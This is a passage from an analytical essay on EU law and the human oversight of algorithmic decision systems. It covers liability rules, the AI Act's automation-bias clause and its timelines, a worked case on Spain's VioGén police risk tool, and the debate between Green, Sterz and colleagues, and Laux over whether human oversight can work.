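EU liability law does little to change this. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

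The revised Product Liability Directive is still in place. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a maker can owe compensation for a defect that causes death, injury or damage to property. A third party's mistake does not reduce the maker's liability to the victim. If a radiologist misses an AI's error, the patient can still claim the full amount from the maker, which may then try to recover a share from the hospital under national law. This makes it harder than in the United States for a company to use the human overseer as a moral crumple zone.

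The directive does not cover an unfair refusal of a job or a loan when the only loss is financial. It also does not help a doctor who overrides a correct warning, because in that case the product was not defective. The liability shield that American doctors have asked for would not help that doctor either.

### The clause on automation bias

Clause (b) appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Their main criticism is that it makes the provider responsible for enabling overseers to remain aware of the bias, when the duty should fall on the deployer, or at least on both. Fatigue, workload, training and accountability all affect how strongly people rely on a machine, and the deployer controls most of these.

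Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider needs to do more than put a paragraph about automation bias in the manual, because Article 14 requires effective oversight and a warning that changes nothing does not provide it. They also argue that deployers share the duty, since the "competence" that Article 26 demands should include knowing about the bias. Skitka's experiments give them some support, since on-screen reminders failed and training helped only in part.

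The clause could also lead providers to overcorrect for automation bias. A provider might design a system that repeatedly warns users its results may be wrong, so that they reject good advice as well as bad. This would harm the deployer and the people it makes decisions about. The Act does not mention this opposite tendency, known as algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the omission may reflect a preference for human error over a transfer of power to machines. That preference is defensible in a law about human autonomy, though a patient may disagree with it if their doctor dismisses a correct warning.

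Enforcement would be difficult. A single decision can't show that an overseer was biased, because a careful person will also sometimes agree with a wrong result. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers were told and the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention, such as forty approvals made four seconds apart.

Experts would also have to know the right decision, and often nobody does. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that the selection rate for any group will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Of ten men and ten women who apply, the system selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the provider's own rule. But one more woman would have made the rates equal, and an overseer could reasonably decide that the process was fair. EU discrimination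 law doesn't use the 80% rule anyway. If the overseer accepts the list, nobody can tell from these numbers whether that was automation bias or sound judgment.

Laux and Ruschemeier also identify a way around the clause. A provider may decide for itself that a system on the high-risk list isn't high-risk if, for example, it is only meant to improve the result of work that a person has already completed. Automation bias could still lead that person to adopt the system's answer. The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people, though, and a risk score that evaluates an individual from personal data normally does.

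Complying with the AI Act also does not settle how the GDPR applies. A bank could train its staff on automation bias and give them every power in Article 14, and the credit score might still count as an automated decision under SCHUFA because the staff draw strongly on it.

### Dates, guidance and a draft standard

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the amending regulation, published in the Official Journal nine days earlier, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union said the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

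Many existing systems will have longer to comply. Under the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act will cover high-risk systems already in use on the starting date only if their design later changes significantly. The amending regulation extends this exemption to new copies of an old model. A company that already sells a hiring tool could therefore keep selling it after December 2027 without meeting Article 14, as long as it didn't significantly change the design. This gives the company a reason not to improve the tool. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

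The guidance is also incomplete. The Commission published its draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems on May 19, 2026. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that the draft has no formal timetable for adoption and will not be binding even when final. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that further guidelines on compliance will follow. Spain's supervisory agency, AESIA, has already issued its own guideline on Article 14.

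A European technical standard may matter more in practice, because a provider that follows an officially recognized standard is presumed to comply with the Act. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on human oversight in August 2026 as part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and it was open for comment until October 7. The draft has sections on how much time an overseer has to react, on overload, on the functions needed to disregard, override or reverse an output, and on testing for automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier had suggested that it would be best to test every oversight arrangement on real people, but doubted that standards bodies would want to impose the cost. The draft seems to go at least part of the way toward such testing. None of its headings concerns what happens to an overseer after an override.

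### A Spanish police officer under the Act

An officer may fill in the VioGén form for a woman reporting violence by her husband and get a result of "high". After speaking to everyone involved, the officer may think "medium" is right, but the ministry's instruction forbids lowering the level. Whether the AI Act would help depends first on whether VioGén is an AI system.

The Act's definition of an AI system, which Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* reproduces, covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions. A system "may" adapt after deployment but need not, so VioGén's fixed cutoffs do not exclude it. It is less clear whether VioGén "infers" its outputs. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues describe both VioGén forms as actuarial tools built with classical statistics and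 not based on AI. Guidelines that the Commission issued in February 2025 exclude systems that only do basic data processing, and list linear and logistic regression among the traditional methods that can fall outside the definition. Laux and Ruschemeier think SCHUFA's system is probably not AI in the legal sense. VioGén is a weighted questionnaire, so it is even less likely to qualify.

Some Spanish writers, however, treat VioGén as high-risk under the Act. *IA que sugiere soluciones* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) does so, but it counts any recommendation from a mathematical or statistical model as AI, which is broader than the Act's wording. The Commission's draft guidelines call tools that assess the risk of domestic violence a "classic example" of a high-risk police use. But they are describing AI systems, and the companion *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles*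 (European Commission, 2026) list being an AI system as a separate requirement, so the example does not settle whether the Act covers VioGén. VioGén is probably outside the Act, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

If so, the officer's rights depend on how the score is calculated. If the ministry replaced the questionnaire's weights with a machine learning model trained on its millions of past assessments, the officer would ask the same questions under the same instruction but would gain the benefit of Article 14. This is an odd result for a safeguard meant to preserve human judgment, because the instruction constrains that judgment equally in both cases.

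If VioGén is an AI system after all, its use is clearly high-risk. It meets the three conditions in the Commission's draft: the police use it, it assesses the risk to a person, and that risk is of becoming the victim of a crime. The ministry, which created VioGén and put it into service, would probably be the provider as well as a deployer.

Clause (d) would change the officer's position most. A system that accepts only higher levels does not let the officer override it "in any particular situation". The ministry could reply that Article 14 requires only what is appropriate and proportionate, and that oversight is meant to reduce risks to safety, which lowering a woman's level could increase. That reply has some force, but it leaves out the other women who need police time and the man, who also has rights and may face closer monitoring. A complete ban on lowering the level is hard to reconcile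 with the clause, but requiring a supervisor to approve any reduction would be much easier to defend.

The duty to consult VioGén would probably survive the Act. The instruction requires a VioGén assessment in every case, while clause (d) would enable the officer to decide not to use the system. But Article 14 governs what a system allows its users to do, and does not prevent a country from requiring them to use it. Article 26 also leaves a deployer's other duties under national law intact. Together, these rules most plausibly mean that the officer must obtain the score and may then disregard it.

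The other clauses would bring smaller changes. Under clause (a), the ministry would have to tell officers much more about how well the levels predict further violence. Clause (c) should let the officer see which answers produced "high", but this may add little because the 2025 protocol already requires the police to tell the woman the most important indicators. A stop button would have almost no use in a questionnaire. The officer could use Article 26 to make an argument about workload, and a ban on lowering the level would be hard to reconcile with that article's requirement that overseers have "authority".

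If the officer then lowered the level and the husband attacked, the Act would give the officer no defense. Because VioGén has been in service since 2007, the ministry would have until August 2, 2030 to make it comply, unless the system is significantly redesigned after December 2027.

### Green's case against human oversight

Ben Green doubts that better clauses would solve the problem. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions. Others emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and others demand that human input be "meaningful", for instance by requiring that people understand the system and can override it. Article 14 takes this last approach.

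Green argues that people can't do what these policies ask. They are poor at telling good algorithmic advice from bad, and explanations of the output do not reliably help. The EDPS, the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, shares some of this doubt in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The flawed assumptions it lists about oversight include the beliefs that a system will hand over to a human in unusual cases and that automation does not influence human judgment.

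Green's second objection is that promising oversight makes a faulty or controversial algorithm look acceptable, so an agency adopts a tool it might otherwise have had to reject. When the tool causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the official who was supposed to oversee it. Loomis is arguably an example, since the court accepted a secret formula partly because judges would weigh it against other evidence. The objection would hold even if overseers caught some errors.

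Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight, in two stages. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one for that decision and provide evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public and its representatives would then review the justification, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without their approval. Under this rule, the Spanish ministry would have had to show in advance that officers correct VioGén's mistakes, or else justify the system without relying on officers to correct it.

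The AI Act contains a weak version of the first stage. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess how most listed high-risk systems will affect fundamental rights, and to describe their oversight measures, before using them. But it doesn't require evidence that the oversight works, and no public vote or approval follows. Police systems are also listed in a closed part of the EU's register, so the public can't review the tools that Green would most want it to see.

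Institutional oversight also has limits. A council can approve a bad tool as easily as an agency can buy one, and its approval would give the tool more legitimacy than a statement about human review would. The council also can't notice a mistake in one person's file.

### Can design make oversight work?

Green's critics accept most of his evidence but think his conclusion is too pessimistic. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues say that an effective overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, adequate access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. On this view, the failures Green collected happen when one of these is missing, and better software, training or working conditions can often supply it.

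The conditions explain some of the earlier cases well. Allegheny's staff could read the original records, and they compensated for many of the miscalculated scores. A VioGén officer has the power only to raise the risk level, doesn't know the weights, and may be too busy or too worried about blame to disagree. But the conditions are demanding, and the Act secures them unevenly. Clauses (a) and (c) provide access to facts, and clause (d) provides power. Training and support may help with self-control. The Act does least about intentions, which depend heavily on what the employer rewards and punishes.

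In a 2024 article on "institutionalised distrust", Johann Laux accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies have long dealt with such officials by designing institutions that do not rely on their virtue. Laux would apply the same principles to oversight, for instance by making overseers justify their decisions, serve for limited periods and decide in groups, and by allowing courts to review the results. This position is fairly close to Green's, but they still disagree about whether institutions should replace the individual overseer as the main safeguard or supervise that person more closely.

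The duty to justify decisions could discourage people from overriding the system. To avoid this, an employer could ask for reasons for a random sample of all decisions, including those that agree with the system.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals prevent discrimination by an AI system they oversee (Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a generic AI that discriminated or one programmed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Those with the fair AI made less gender-biased choices, although their own biases still had an effect.

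This strongly supports Green's first objection, because the participants were professionals working on tasks from their own fields. It also shows that repairing the system achieved what supervising it did not. In later interviews, participants said that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, their intentions did not fit the role, and an override button would not have changed those intentions.

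Another, simpler reason may be that discrimination is a pattern across many decisions, and an overseer sees them one at a time. Suppose that, among equally qualified applicants, a fair system would recommend women 50% of the time and a biased one 40% of the time. In 20 cases, the biased system would recommend about eight women, but the fair one would recommend eight or fewer about a quarter of the time by chance, so even an attentive overseer could not tell them apart. Over 2,000 cases, the biased system would recommend about 800 women and the fair one about 1,000, a difference that anyone with access to the totals could see.

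Different errors therefore need different overseers. An employer or regulator can find a biased formula by examining the totals, a check that Green's proposal would require before anyone used the formula. Only somebody who reads the individual file is likely to notice that the system has the wrong man's record, and that person needs the time to look and the freedom to act on what they find.
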